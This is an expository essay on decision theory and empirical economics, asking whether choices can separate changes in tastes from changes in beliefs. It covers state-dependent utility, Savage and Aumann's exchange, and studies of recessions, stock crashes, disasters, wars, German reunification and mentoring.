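The theory could be tested directly against a utility model. Leibo and colleagues note that a network trained only on material from 1950 would absorb different norms about authority and the sexes from one trained on material from 2025. Researchers could train a network on material from before a reform, use it to predict how people will respond, and compare its forecast with that of a utility model estimated from the same years. Lucas's warning gives a reason to expect the network to forecast poorly, because it has learned how people behaved under the old rules. But it has also learned how people argue with, imitate and disapprove of one another, which a demand curve leaves out. The theory can therefore describe behavior that a utility model can't, but nobody will know whether it forecasts better until somebody runs such a comparison.

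It does differ from the other theories in not keeping beliefs and tastes separate. Savage's model separates probabilities from utilities, and Marta's ratings and Tom's weighing relation are likewise separate from their beliefs about jobs and lunches. Alice has only sentences, such as "Alice likes to eat apples", "it is forbidden to eat apples" and "Alice has a feast in an hour". These all enter her deliberation in the same form, and each can change what she does. An observer can still sort them into tastes, norms and beliefs, but the mechanism that produces her behaviour doesn't use the distinction.

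## Can choices reveal whether a taste or a belief has changed?

Stigler and Becker hold tastes constant and explain changes in behaviour by costs and information, while Bowles and Gintis argue that institutions change what people want as well as what they expect. Both sides need to tell a new taste from a new belief, and much of their evidence is what people choose. But in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, even a complete record of someone's bets doesn't show which of the two has changed.

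### Two readings of one bet

Ruth sells ice cream from a cart. She is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays $2 if it stays dry. Perhaps she thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather. Or perhaps she thinks the two are equally likely, but a dollar is worth twice as much to her on wet days because she earns so little.

Write p for a probability and v for what an extra dollar is worth to her, with R for rain and D for dry weather. If a ticket's value to her is proportional to its prize, her indifference means that

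p_R × v_R × 1 = p_D × v_D × 2, so (p_R ÷ p_D) × (v_R ÷ v_D) = 2.

Her choice determines the product of the two ratios but not either ratio by itself. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not it rains, she thinks the chance of rain is two-thirds. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her in the rain, she thinks the chance is one-half, and if it is worth half as much, four-fifths.

More bets on the weather would not help, as Baccelli (2019) shows in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. Suppose Ruth values a bet by adding up p(s) × u(x, s) over the states s, where u(x, s) is the utility of receiving x in state s. Take any other set of probabilities q(s), none of them zero, and define a new utility u′(x, s) = (p(s) ÷ q(s)) × u(x, s). Then in every state

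q(s) × u′(x, s) = p(s) × u(x, s),

so the two descriptions give every bet the same value. An economist who had seen Ruth choose between all possible bets on the weather could still attribute to her any chance of rain above 0 and below 1. Economists call this a failure of identification, because even unlimited data of this kind could not show which description is true. The cause is state-dependent utility, meaning that the value of an outcome may depend on which state of the world occurs. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, report that Kenneth Arrow had claimed in 1974 that observation can't uniquely separate tastes from beliefs in such cases.

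Both descriptions of Ruth predict the same bets, so a bookmaker doesn't need to know which is true, but a city official might. Suppose the city starts to make up street vendors' lost earnings on wet days. If Ruth wanted money in the rain because she was short of it, she will now value $1 in the rain the same as $1 in the dry. If she expected rain, she will still want $2 in the dry to give up $1 in the rain. Ruth's past bets can't show which she would do, and this is the kind of forecast that worried Lucas.

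### Savage's assumption and Aumann's letter

Savage obtained a single set of probabilities by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. On that assumption, Ruth must assign rain a probability of two-thirds. Savage imposed two conditions on choices that seem to express the assumption, though he did not state it directly. First, if a person prefers one outcome to another, she must also prefer it within any event that matters to her choices. Second, if she would rather bet on one event than on another, changing the size of the prize must not reverse her preference. Someone who wants to carry an umbrella in the rain but not in the sun breaks the first condition, as Karni and Schmeidler (1991) point out in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*.

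The game theorist Robert Aumann put a harder case to Savage in a private letter, later published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987). A man's wife is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. His bets on the outcome may not reveal what he thinks of her chances, because his life would be very different without her, and anything he won might have a different value to him.

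In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) considers four ways Mr Smith might react to his wife's death. In all four cases, $x is worth x to him if she lives. The table shows what happens when a decision theorist applies Savage's method.

| If his wife dies, Mr Smith would be | Value of $x if she dies | Chance of death he believes in | What the decision theorist finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| more cautious | √x | 1/2 | his bets change with the size of the prize |
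| an ascetic who dislikes money | −x | 1/3 | he prefers a ticket that can never win to one that pays if she dies |
| devastated | the same for every x | 1/2 | he seems certain that she will live |
| downhearted | x ÷ 2 | 1/2 | he seems to put the chance of death at 1/3 |

The first two violate Savage's conditions. Suppose the cautious Mr Smith compares a bet on his wife's death with a bet on an event that can happen only if she lives, and that he thinks has a one in ten chance. With a prize of $100, the bet on her death is worth ½ × √100 = 5 and the other is worth ⅒ × 100 = 10. With a prize of $9, they are worth 1.5 and 0.9. His preference between the bets reverses when the prize changes, so the decision theorist at least knows that something is wrong.

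The other two husbands meet all of Savage's conditions, yet the method gives a false answer with no sign of error. Baccelli concludes that the conditions guarantee only that one can describe such a person as valuing money equally in every state, not that the description is correct.

Savage's answer to such cases was to describe the outcomes more fully. Mr Smith receives either "$50 and the operation has failed" or "$50 and the operation has succeeded", rather than just $50. Because the state is now part of the outcome, the outcome's value can't vary with the state. But Savage's theory also requires Mr Smith to rank acts that give the same outcome in every state, and some of these are now impossible, such as receiving "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation has failed. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) quotes Savage's admission to Aumann that the problem was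 serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

An example that Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane published in 1990 shows that the problem can arise without a tragedy. In a simple version, a dollar buys one euro in state A and half a euro in state B, and a trader is indifferent between receiving $1 in A and $1 in B. An economist who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both states infers that she thinks them equally likely. But a euro is worth $1 in A and $2 in B, so she values a euro in B twice as highly as a euro in A. A colleague who assumes that a euro is worth the same to her in both states therefore infers that she gives B a probability of two-thirds. The trader satisfies Savage's conditions whichever currency they use. At most one of the currencies can have the same value to her in both states, and her bets don't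 show which one does, if either.

An economist who needs a set of probabilities can pick one by convention. Karni and Schmeidler proposed in 1991 to scale utility so that, at a person's present wealth, one more dollar is worth the same in every state. A well-known result of Arrow's still holds with these probabilities: a risk-averse investor puts some money into a risky asset exactly when its expected return is higher than that of a safe one. But Karni and Schmeidler acknowledge that the probabilities need not represent the investor's beliefs. They may also change when she becomes richer, even if she has learned nothing about the asset.

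### Asking people

The simplest remedy is to ask Ruth how likely she thinks rain is. Economists prefer bets because they show which beliefs a person will act on, whereas Ruth loses nothing by answering inaccurately. Paying her for accuracy would give her a stake in the answer, but the payment is itself a bet on the weather. If she receives $1 minus the square of her error, a forecast of 0.7 earns her 91 cents if it rains and 51 cents if it doesn't. She would do best to report her true belief if a dollar were worth the same to her in any weather. But if she thinks the chance of rain is one half and a dollar is worth twice as much to her in the rain, she does best to report two-thirds. According to Tsakas, almost all of economists' methods for eliciting beliefs have this weakness.

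Robert Nau has argued that economists should therefore accept that only people's own reports can reveal their beliefs. That gives up the aim of grounding beliefs in behaviour, but the reports still have value as evidence. An unpaid answer from Ruth, who has no reason to mislead anyone about the weather, may be better evidence of her beliefs than a paid one.

In Karni and Schmeidler's 1980 theory, people say what they would want if the odds were known. Their example is a football fan who can watch a match in the stadium or at home, and who can say before hearing the weather forecast that he will go only if the chance of rain is below ten per cent. Ruth could likewise be asked to suppose that the chance of rain is one half. If she still finds $1 in the rain as good as $2 in the dry, then a dollar is worth twice as much to her in the rain, and her original indifference implies that she thinks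 the chance is one half. If she instead finds $1 in the rain as good as $1 in the dry, then a dollar is worth the same to her in either weather, and her original indifference implies that she thinks the chance is two-thirds.

She may not fully adopt the odds she is told to suppose, in which case her answers reveal another product of two unknowns. Karni and Schmeidler deal with this by having her also compare prospects with different odds, including certainties such as "it rains and you have $1" and "it is dry and you have nothing". They concede that it is hard to imagine anyone actually facing that choice. Baccelli calls such comparisons "impossible choices", since a person always acts on the beliefs she has and can't choose between two sets of them. He considers them necessary for a full solution when she has no influence over the event. An economist who uses them is adding data that could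 not come from observing ordinary behaviour.

### People who can influence the outcome

Jacques Drèze, who published Aumann's and Savage's letters with his own chapter *Decision theory with moral hazard and state-dependent preferences*, looked for the missing evidence in the outcomes people try to bring about. The term "moral hazard" comes from insurance, where a generous policy can make a homeowner careless with fire. *State-dependent utility and decision theory* (Drèze and Rustichini, 2000) presents moral hazard and hypothetical preferences as the two sources of evidence to use when ordinary choices can't identify beliefs.

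Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, gives the example of a manager who can recommend for or against someone's promotion, and so move its probability anywhere between one quarter and three quarters. Suppose she cares about the promotion only because she has bet on it, and an economist sees her bets but not her recommendations. She will recommend for the promotion if she gains more from her bet when it happens, and against it if she gains more when it doesn't. The economist will therefore see her trade dollars she receives if the promotion happens for dollars she receives if it doesn't at one rate in the first kind of bet and at a different rate in the second. The rate changes at bets that leave her equally well off either way.

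This switch supplies the missing ratio. Suppose it occurs at bets that pay twice as much without the promotion as with it. A dollar is then worth twice as much to her if the promotion happens. If she trades at 6 to 1 on one side of the switch and 2 to 3 on the other, the economist can divide both rates by two to recover her odds, 3 to 1 and 1 to 3. Edi Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* also relies on bets that leave a person equally well off whatever happens. Karni assumes that economists can observe what people do to influence events as well as how they bet.

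The method needs favourable conditions like those in the example, where the manager's influence costs her nothing and a dollar's value to her doesn't depend on which bet she holds. Baccelli shows that without the second condition, the original problem returns for each bet separately. He argues, against Drèze and Karni, that influence over events is not enough in general. The method also doesn't help with Ruth, because she can't influence whether it rains.

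Baccelli found that influence isn't always necessary either. Suppose Ruth has no definite probability of rain in mind, only a range from one quarter to three quarters, and she judges each bet by the probability in that range that makes it look worst. This rule is one explanation for the choices people make with Ellsberg's urns. Her trading rate will then also switch at bets that leave her equally well off in rain and in sunshine, so an economist can infer the relative value of a dollar and then the range. Beliefs are thus hardest to recover from the ideally consistent chooser of Savage's theory. Baccelli adds that the range may reflect Ruth's dislike of uncertainty as well as her beliefs, so even after separating the range from the value of a dollar, the economist may be unable to tell those two apart.

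### Adding a second uncertainty

Tsakas's method needs neither influence nor imaginary odds. He considers a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed, so she would gain $90,000 if he stays paralysed and lose $10,000 if he recovers. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, her indifference implies that she thinks he has a 90 per cent chance of recovery. If she would value money three times as much with him healthy to share it, it implies a 75 per cent chance.

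Now suppose the husband enters a drug trial without knowing it. His wife knows that he has an equal chance of receiving the drug or a placebo, but not which he received. She cares about his health, and given his health she doesn't care which one he took. An economist can offer her bets that pay only if he recovers. Suppose she is indifferent between a prize if he recovers and had the drug, and a 60 per cent chance of the same prize if he recovers. Both bets pay only if he recovers, so any special value money has for her in that case affects them equally, and she must think there is a 60 per cent chance that he had the drug, given that he recovers. Suppose similar bets that pay only if he stays paralysed show that she puts the chance he had the drug at 20 per cent in that case.

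Write r for the chance of recovery she believes in before she knows which treatment he had. Her two answers must be consistent with the even chance that he had the drug, so

0.6r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.5, which gives r = 0.75.

The chance that he recovers after a placebo is then (0.4 × 0.75) ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, which is what she would have believed if there had been no trial. The method fails if she thinks the drug does nothing, because both answers will then be 50 per cent and any value of r will fit.

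Tsakas compares the drug to an instrumental variable. Statisticians use one when a suspected cause is correlated with unobserved influences on the outcome. The instrument shifts the cause and affects the outcome only through it. In both cases the researcher replaces an assumption that is hard to believe with one that is easier to defend. Here, instead of assuming that the wife values money equally whether or not her husband recovers, the researcher assumes only that she doesn't care which pill he took once she knows how he is. Even this would be false if the drug had unpleasant side effects.

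### Changing information alone

Even if an experiment gives people news and changes nothing else, their choices can still fit more than one combination of beliefs and tastes. Suppose Ruth treats $1 in the rain like $2 in the dry. She may think the odds of rain are 2 to 1, or she may think they are even and value a dollar twice as much in the rain. She then hears a wet forecast from a weather service that says "wet" before 80 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones. By Bayes's rule, the forecast multiplies her odds of rain by four, to 8 to 1 in the first case and 4 to 1 in the second. In both cases, she will now treat $1 in the rain like $8 in the dry. Karni and Schmeidler noted in 1991 that, in general, rival descriptions that fit the same choices before the news still fit the same choices after it.

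We therefore can't infer Ruth's original belief from the forecast, but we can use the forecast to judge a change. If she trusts the service and reasons by Bayes's rule, a change in belief should multiply her trading rate by four, whatever she believed at the start. If the rate rises tenfold, either she has misjudged the forecast or the experiment has also changed how much she cares about money in the rain.

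To recover the original belief, an economist needs more evidence, such as how often people make each choice. In 2019 Jay Lu proposed a method that uses repeated choices as the analyst varies the information people receive. In Ruth's case, the two readings imply different numbers of wet forecasts. If the chance of rain is two-thirds, the service will say "wet" on 60 per cent of days, and if it is one half, on 50 per cent. An economist can count the days on which Ruth bets like someone who has heard a wet forecast. But that count depends on how often it actually rains, so it reveals her beliefs only if they match that frequency, which they would not if she were a pessimist. Tsakas calls Lu's method very promising, though it may require a great deal of data.

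### What it takes to show that a taste has changed

Ruth's bets are an unusually hard case because she has to weigh a dollar in one possible world against a dollar in another. Anna's switch from coffee to tea is easier to interpret. If a conclusive test shows that coffee is harmless, she knows which world she is in, so whether she goes back to coffee depends only on what she wants in that world.

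News is seldom so conclusive, and without such news it can be very hard to tell a change in taste from a change in belief, even where no theorem rules it out. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which uses language models as its illustrative application, estimates beliefs and utilities together from choices under uncertainty. Such choices can allow precise estimates of expected utilities but give little information about beliefs and utilities separately, because a shift in one can almost exactly offset a shift in the other.

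Consumption capital adds a third possibility. Suppose a town introduces free music lessons, and ten years later a typical resident will pay up to £20 for a concert ticket instead of £10. Let her limit be p × S × v, where p is how likely she thinks the concert is to be good, S is the appreciation she would get from a good one, and v is what a unit of appreciation is worth to her. Her original limit was 0.5 × 2 × £10 = £10. Doubling any of the three numbers gives £20. She may have learned that the local orchestra is reliable, she may have become a better listener, as Stigler and Becker would suggest, or she may care more about music, as Gintis might say.

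Ticket sales fit all three explanations, so neither side can count them as evidence against the other. An economist could offer the resident a full refund after any bad concert. She would then pay only for good ones, so her limit would become S × v. Before the lessons, that limit would have been £20. If it is still £20 ten years later, only her belief has changed. If it is £40, her skill or her taste has changed, and a listening test could show whether S has doubled. The economist can infer a change in v only by ruling out the other explanations, so a poor listening test would lead him to mistake skill for taste.

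Bowles's evidence needs a similar check. The workers in Karasek's study who became more passive in politics may have come to care less about it, or they may have stopped expecting to achieve anything by taking part. A researcher could show some of them convincing evidence that local campaigns succeed. If they became active again, their jobs had probably lowered their expectations, not their concern for politics.

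Economists can also separate changes in taste from changes in belief by assumption. In the standard dynamic model that *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) starts from, a person may learn about her future tastes from events, but the process that generates those tastes is fixed outside the model, so any effect of news is a change in belief. The paper's alternative lets preferences evolve within the model. The distinction is exact in both, but an economist who adopts the standard model assumes from the start that experience doesn't alter tastes.

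Beliefs and tastes can be distinct even when choices don't reveal them separately. Similarly, a rectangle has a definite length and width, even though someone who knows only that its area is twelve square metres can't work them out. In Baccelli's example, Mr Smith has a definite belief about his wife's operation, but his bets don't reveal it. Tsakas likewise assumes that the wife has an actual belief about her husband's recovery, which is why it makes sense to look for a better way to measure it. Leibo and colleagues make a different claim in their pattern-completion theory, that the process behind people's choices doesn't separate wants from beliefs at all. Ruth's indifference between her two tickets is no evidence for that claim, because it would look the same if she had a precise forecast in mind and an equally precise idea of what a dollar is worth on a wet day.

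## Do experiences and institutions change preferences lastingly?

An economist can see from Ruth's bets that something about her has changed, but not whether it was her tastes or her beliefs. Most research on how experience forms preferences starts from changes like this. Economists look for a recession, a war or a border that affected some people and spared others like them, then compare the two groups years later. The comparison can show that the event had an effect and how long it lasted, but researchers need further evidence to find out whether tastes changed, and few of them have it.

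### Growing up in a recession

Giuliano and Spilimbergo (2025), in *Aggregate Shocks and the Formation of Preferences and Beliefs*, review several decades of this work. They conclude that large shocks affect people's politics, their attitudes to risk and their trust in institutions, and that the effects are strongest and last longest in people who were young adults at the time. This fits the impressionable-years hypothesis in psychology, that people form their core attitudes between about 18 and 25 and change them little afterwards. Other psychologists think that openness to change declines gradually or lasts throughout life.

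The effect of a recession in youth is hard to isolate because people born in the same year share many other experiences. Americans who turned 20 in 1932 lived through the Depression, but also through the Second World War and the arrival of television. Giuliano and Spilimbergo use an American survey that records where people lived at 16, so they can compare people of the same age whose home regions fared differently. Those who experienced a severe recession when young were more likely to vote for the right and less supportive of redistribution. The effect is small. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure is associated with a fall of 0.017 standard deviations in voting for a Democratic president, about the same as the fall associated with being unemployed.

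There is reason for some caution about the direction of the effect. In 2014 Giuliano and Spilimbergo published an earlier version of this study, in which recessions moved the young to the left. The journal later retracted it because the results could not be replicated. The new study covers more years and countries, and again finds that the impressionable years matter most, but it finds a shift to the right. They cite a study of the US Congress that supports the new direction. Members who had experienced a recession in early adulthood were about 0.15 standard deviations more conservative than their colleagues.

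The same review describes a financial crisis that hit Israel's kibbutzim, communal settlements run on socialist lines, between 1989 and 1996. Members of the worst-hit kibbutzim moved to the right in national elections. At first the shift was similar at all ages, but it lasted only among younger members. Terrorist attacks also tend to move voters to the right, but there is little evidence that the effect lasts.

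None of this shows that recessions change tastes. People who start work in a recession tend to earn less for years, so self-interest alone should make them want more redistribution, but they want less. That is evidence against income as the explanation, but a change in beliefs could still explain it. They may have concluded that governments waste money in a crisis. The explanation proposed in the kibbutz study is that the crisis led members to question whether socialism works. Trade may also change beliefs. In a study of 74 countries, people who were in their twenties when their country traded more with democracies later supported democracy more strongly, while trade with autocracies had no effect. They may have learned what democracies can deliver. Giuliano and Spilimbergo acknowledge that most survey questions don't distinguish preferences from beliefs.

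A study of about 65,000 people in 75 countries combined trust, altruism and two kinds of reciprocity into one measure of how prosocial people are. Those who had lived through a recession in their impressionable years scored lower, by about as much as men score below women. They were mainly less willing to return a kindness; altruism and trust, measured separately, did not differ significantly. This is better evidence of a changed taste than a shift in votes, because the decision to return a kindness already received depends little on forecasts. But altruism is at least as close to a pure taste, and it hardly changed.

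### Stock market crashes and the fear of risk

Americans who lived through the Great Depression had a reputation for avoiding stocks for the rest of their lives. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel used surveys of American households' finances from 1960 to 2007 to test whether people's lifetime experience of the stock market predicts how much financial risk they take. For each household, they calculated a weighted average of real stock returns since the head of the household was born, and estimated the weight for each year from the data.

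The weights they found fall almost in a straight line, from the most recent year to zero at birth. On an exactly straight line, someone aged a gives the return of k years ago a weight of

(a − k) ÷ [a(a − 1) ÷ 2].

For a 30-year-old in 2009, the 2008 return has a weight of 29 ÷ 435, or 6.7 per cent. Its weight falls to 29 ÷ 780, or 3.7 per cent, when she is 40, and to 1.6 per cent when she is 60. Malmendier and Nagel's own estimates are nearly the same, at 6.7, 3.8 and 1.7 per cent.

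In 2008 American shares lost about 36 per cent in real terms, compared with an average gain of 8.2 per cent a year since 1871. The latest year has a weight of 6.7 per cent in a 30-year-old's experienced return, so the shortfall of 44 percentage points lowers that return by about 3 points. By Malmendier and Nagel's estimates, this should reduce the proportion of 30-year-olds who own shares by about 6 percentage points, from about 20 per cent. The effect is half as large for 60-year-olds, who have more years to average over.

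People's willingness to take risks may also change because they get older or richer. Malmendier and Nagel adjust for age, income, wealth and the year of the survey. Market history also helps them separate the effect of experience from that of age. In the 1960s older people had the worse experience of the market because they had lived through the Depression, but by the early 1980s young people did, because they had known little but the poor returns of the 1970s. The gap in share ownership between old and young changed in line with these experiences, which an effect of age alone would not explain.

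Both a new taste and a new belief could explain these results. In a standard model, an investor puts this fraction of her wealth into shares:

expected return above the safe rate ÷ (risk aversion × variance of returns).

Suppose an investor expects shares to return 6 percentage points more than a savings account, the variance of share returns is 0.04 and her risk aversion is 3. She then holds 0.06 ÷ (3 × 0.04), or 50 per cent, of her portfolio in shares. If a crash lowers the expected advantage of shares to 4.5 percentage points, she reduces her holding to 37.5 per cent. She makes the same reduction if the crash leaves her expectations unchanged but raises her risk aversion to 4.

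In an early summary, Malmendier and Nagel said that they did not try to separate tastes from beliefs, but their published 2011 study goes further. Experience of shares predicts who owns shares but not who owns bonds, and experience of bonds predicts only who owns bonds. A person who had become more averse to risk in general would avoid both. In a survey of investors' expectations, each additional percentage point of experienced return was also associated with an expected return 0.5 to 0.6 points higher. For the 30-year-old in 2009, whose experienced return fell by 3 points, this implies that her expected return would fall by 1.5 to 1.8 points, about as much as in the example. Someone could still develop a dislike of shares in particular, and Giuliano and Spilimbergo conclude that a change in tastes remains possible but that beliefs play a significant part.

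These beliefs are odd because most people seem to base them on the years they have lived through, even though anybody can look up how shares have performed since 1871. A good statistician would give the crash of 1929 the same weight whether or not she remembered it. Generations with the same tastes and access to the same information can therefore invest differently for decades. This lasting difference in behaviour probably reflects a difference in beliefs, although economists sometimes treat a long-lasting change in behaviour as a sign that tastes have changed.

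Ampudia and Ehrmann (2015), in *Macroeconomic Experiences and Risk Taking of Euro Area Households*, found the same link between experienced returns and risk-taking in the euro area. But Cordes and Dierkes (2017), in *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, report that the economic growth people have lived through predicts share ownership among those who grew up in West Germany but not among those who grew up in the communist East. East Germans may have learned to interpret the same economic news differently, although they had also had much less time to learn about markets.

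Researchers can also measure beliefs and tastes separately as people invest. *How return and risk experiences shape investor beliefs and preferences* matches investors' brokerage records with monthly surveys of the returns they expect, the risk they see and the risk they are willing to bear. After good returns, investors expected higher returns, saw less risk and became more tolerant of it, so both their beliefs and their reported tastes changed. But month-to-month changes may not last, and an investor who says she is happy to take risks may partly mean that she does not expect to lose.

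### Farmers, floods and wars

No such surveys exist for earlier periods. Levin and Vidart (2026), in *The Yeoman's Portfolio*, instead estimate the risk aversion of American farmers between 1889 and 1929 from the crops they planted. A farmer who devotes his land to a steady, low-return crop when a riskier one would pay better on average is giving up income for safety. The median county had a risk aversion of 3.23, within the range economists usually assume today. Risk aversion rose between 1889 and 1909, a period of depressions and unstable prices, and fell during the boom of the 1910s and the speculation that followed.

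To separate tastes from beliefs, Levin and Vidart assume that farmers based their expectations on crop revenues over the previous ten years. If farmers had longer memories, as Malmendier and Nagel's investors do, then a farmer who in 1909 still feared a repeat of the 1890s would count as more risk-averse when he was only more pessimistic. The estimates also predict other behaviour. Farmers in counties with higher estimated risk aversion took out fewer mortgages, bought fewer war bonds and adopted tractors more slowly. This suggests that the estimates reflect a real difference among farmers, but pessimism would also make people wary of debt and new machines.

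Researchers like to study natural disasters because these have precise dates and nobody chooses them, but the results conflict. According to the studies that Giuliano and Spilimbergo collect, the 2004 tsunami made villagers in Thailand about 20 per cent more averse to risk, while people who had fled Hurricane Katrina took more risks than usual soon afterwards. In Indonesia, people who had been through floods and earthquakes were more cautious because they thought another disaster was more likely and would be worse. In Fiji, a cyclone in 2012 led Fijians of Indian descent to expect larger losses but did not change the expectations or risk attitudes of indigenous Fijians, whose communities share losses widely. In the studies that asked about expectations, changed beliefs explain much of the caution.

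War has a more consistent effect on how people treat one another. Michal Bauer and colleagues combined 16 studies, covering more than 40 countries, and found that people exposed to wartime violence cooperated more with members of their own group, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They found no significant effect on cooperation with outsiders or on trust. In some of these studies people gave away real money or tokens, so the result depends less on self-reports. The effect could still partly reflect beliefs rather than preferences, since people whose neighbours stood by them have reason to expect help in return.

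### East and West Germans

In *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used Germany's division from 1945 to 1990 and its later reunification to test whether a political system changes what people want from the state. Their data came from a large German survey that asked in 1997 and 2002 who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the elderly and people who need care. Answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces". The sample contained about 11,400 responses from West Germans and 7,000 from people who had lived in the East before reunification.

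In 1997 East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to want the state to provide for people, depending on the question. By 2002 the gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would close 20 to 40 years after reunification if it kept shrinking at the same rate. When they followed only the people who had answered in both years, they still found about two-thirds of the narrowing. So most of it came from individuals changing their answers, and about a third came from old people dying and young people growing up.

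This is in some tension with the impressionable-years hypothesis. Many East Germans who had formed their views of the state long before 1990 were still revising them in middle age. Communism seems to have strongly influenced their views without fixing them for life.

At most part of the gap seems to arise because East Germans were poorer and so had more to gain from the state. When Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln adjusted for income and for government payments to households, the gap changed little. Adjusting for the public money that flows to each region removed about a quarter of it. East Germans were also 11 percentage points more likely to think that social conditions determine a person's possibilities in life, and people who think so tend to want more from the state. Adjusting for this belief reduced the gap only slightly, which Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln take as evidence that communism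 also affected preferences directly.

But other beliefs could matter too. A woman in Leipzig may want the state to provide pensions because she has seen it do so reliably and has never dealt with a private insurer. Her cousin in Hamburg may have had the opposite experience. Both could want a secure old age equally. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reason that if some services had worked better in the East, West Germans would prefer them too, unless the two groups had different information. After 45 years of separation, they very likely did.

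In 2020 the economists Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann challenged the comparison. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had assumed that the two parts of Germany were alike before 1945, and had shown that income per head was almost the same in both in the 1920s and 1930s. Becker and his colleagues looked at more characteristics and found that many already differed across the future border. They added that the war and the occupying armies had affected the two sides differently, and that the many people who left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961 were not a random selection.

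A rough calculation suggests that even strongly selective emigration from East Germany would leave much of the East-West gap in support for state provision unexplained. By Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln's count, about 3 million of 19 million people left. If half of all Germans favoured state provision at first, but only a fifth of those who left did, support among the 16 million who stayed would rise to about 56 per cent. If the leavers joined 50 million West Germans, support there would fall to about 48 per cent. The resulting gap of 7 points is about half the smallest gap in the 1997 survey. Older regional differences could account for some of the rest.

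Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln's best answer to both objections is that the gap narrowed among the same people within five years of the first survey. This is hard to explain if East Germans' views came only from who had stayed, or from a regional culture older than communism. Their evidence on age is less decisive. The gap was 3 to 11 points among people born after 1975 and 21 to 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier, which fits the idea that each year under communism added to the effect. But the oldest people had also grown up in pre-war Germany, so they would show the largest gap if its regions had already differed.

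Convergence has since slowed. Twenty-seven years after reunification, East Germans still wanted more redistribution than West Germans, and there are signs of a similar difference among people born after 1990. The East Germans in this younger group never lived under communism, so their parents may have passed the preference on, as in Bisin and Verdier's model. They also grew up in a poorer region, which is a reason to want redistribution whatever their parents taught them.

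### A mentor for a year

A randomised experiment avoids the problem that two groups may have differed to begin with. In *The Formation of Prosociality* (2020), Fabian Kosse and colleagues invited German families with children in primary school to take part in a mentoring programme, and a lottery decided which of the children from disadvantaged homes got a mentor. The mentors, mostly university students, met the children regularly for about a year to talk, cook or visit places together. The children with mentors became more prosocial than those without, and remained so two years after the programme ended.

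This meets Bowles's requirement that a changed preference should show up outside the situation that produced it, because the mentors had left by then, so the children were no longer trying to please them. The experiment is less clear about whether tastes or beliefs changed, because the researchers combined three measures: how much the children gave away in a game, how far they said they trusted others, and how helpful their mothers said they were in daily life. Trust is largely a belief about other people, and a child with a kind mentor has good reason to trust others. The giving game comes closest to measuring a taste, since the child gives something up and gets nothing in return.

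Childhood experiences do not always change preferences lastingly. Experiments with children and adults after wars in Georgia and Sierra Leone suggest that people exposed to violence between ages 7 and 20 come to favour their own group. But a study of 17 African countries found that people who had lived through a war before age 15 differed little from others in their political engagement, trust, or support for democracy and equality.

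### Fairness in fifteen societies

Joseph Henrich and colleagues, among them Bowles and Gintis, ran the ultimatum game in 15 small societies of foragers, herders and farmers. If everyone cared only about money, proposers would offer almost nothing and the other players would accept it. People did not play this way in any of the societies. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent of the sum among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers were larger in societies that traded more in markets, and in those where making a living required cooperation with people outside the family.

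The result surprised people who expected markets to make everyone selfish, and it fits poorly with Bowles's account of how anonymous trade undermines generous habits. But a correlation across 15 societies can't show that markets make people fair. Fair-minded societies may find it easier to trade with strangers, or something else, such as contact with missionaries or schools, may encourage both fairness and trade. Within each society, people who traded more did not consistently make larger offers, so the effect, if there is one, works more through shared norms than through a person's own experience of trading.

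Offers in this game also depend on beliefs. A selfish proposer will offer half if she expects her partner to turn down anything less. Players also seem to have drawn on familiar situations when deciding how to play. The Orma of Kenya played a related game in which everyone contributes to a common pot, and they named it after *harambee*, their custom of collecting money for village projects. They may have been following the rule for *harambee* without being more generous in general. The experiments are strong evidence that people in different societies play the same game differently, but much weaker evidence about why.

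### How stable are measured preferences?

If tastes are stable, people should give similar answers when researchers measure their tastes twice. In 2015 Yating Chuang and Laura Schechter reviewed studies that had done this and added their own, from villages in Paraguay. Villagers' answers to survey questions about how they treat others were fairly stable over the years, but their choices in experiments were not. For risk aversion, the correlation between rounds was close to zero. Yet Chuang and Schechter found no systematic evidence that misfortunes between rounds had changed villagers' choices in the experiments.

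This combination suggests that the experiments measured preferences badly. Suppose a fraction r of the variation in people's scores reflects real differences in taste and the rest is noise, and let s be the correlation between people's true tastes in one year and the next. Their scores will then have a correlation of r × s. A correlation of 0.36 could mean stable tastes and a poor test (r = 0.4, s = 0.9), or unstable tastes and a good test (r = 0.9, s = 0.4).

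A third measurement can distinguish a poor test from unstable tastes, provided the test stays equally reliable and tastes drift at a steady rate. The correlation between scores two years apart should then be r × s², where r is the test's reliability and s is the stability of tastes over one year. If tastes are stable and the test is poor, the correlation will be 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.32, almost as high as before. If the test is good and tastes are unstable, it will drop to 0.9 × 0.16, or 0.14. Studies that find changed choices over only two rounds therefore can't show that people's tastes changed.

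High correlations can also mislead, by making tastes look more stable than they are. If a crash made everyone more risk-averse by the same amount, people's ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect, even though everyone's tastes had changed. Studies of a crash's effects therefore need to compare average risk aversion before and after, as well as the correlation.

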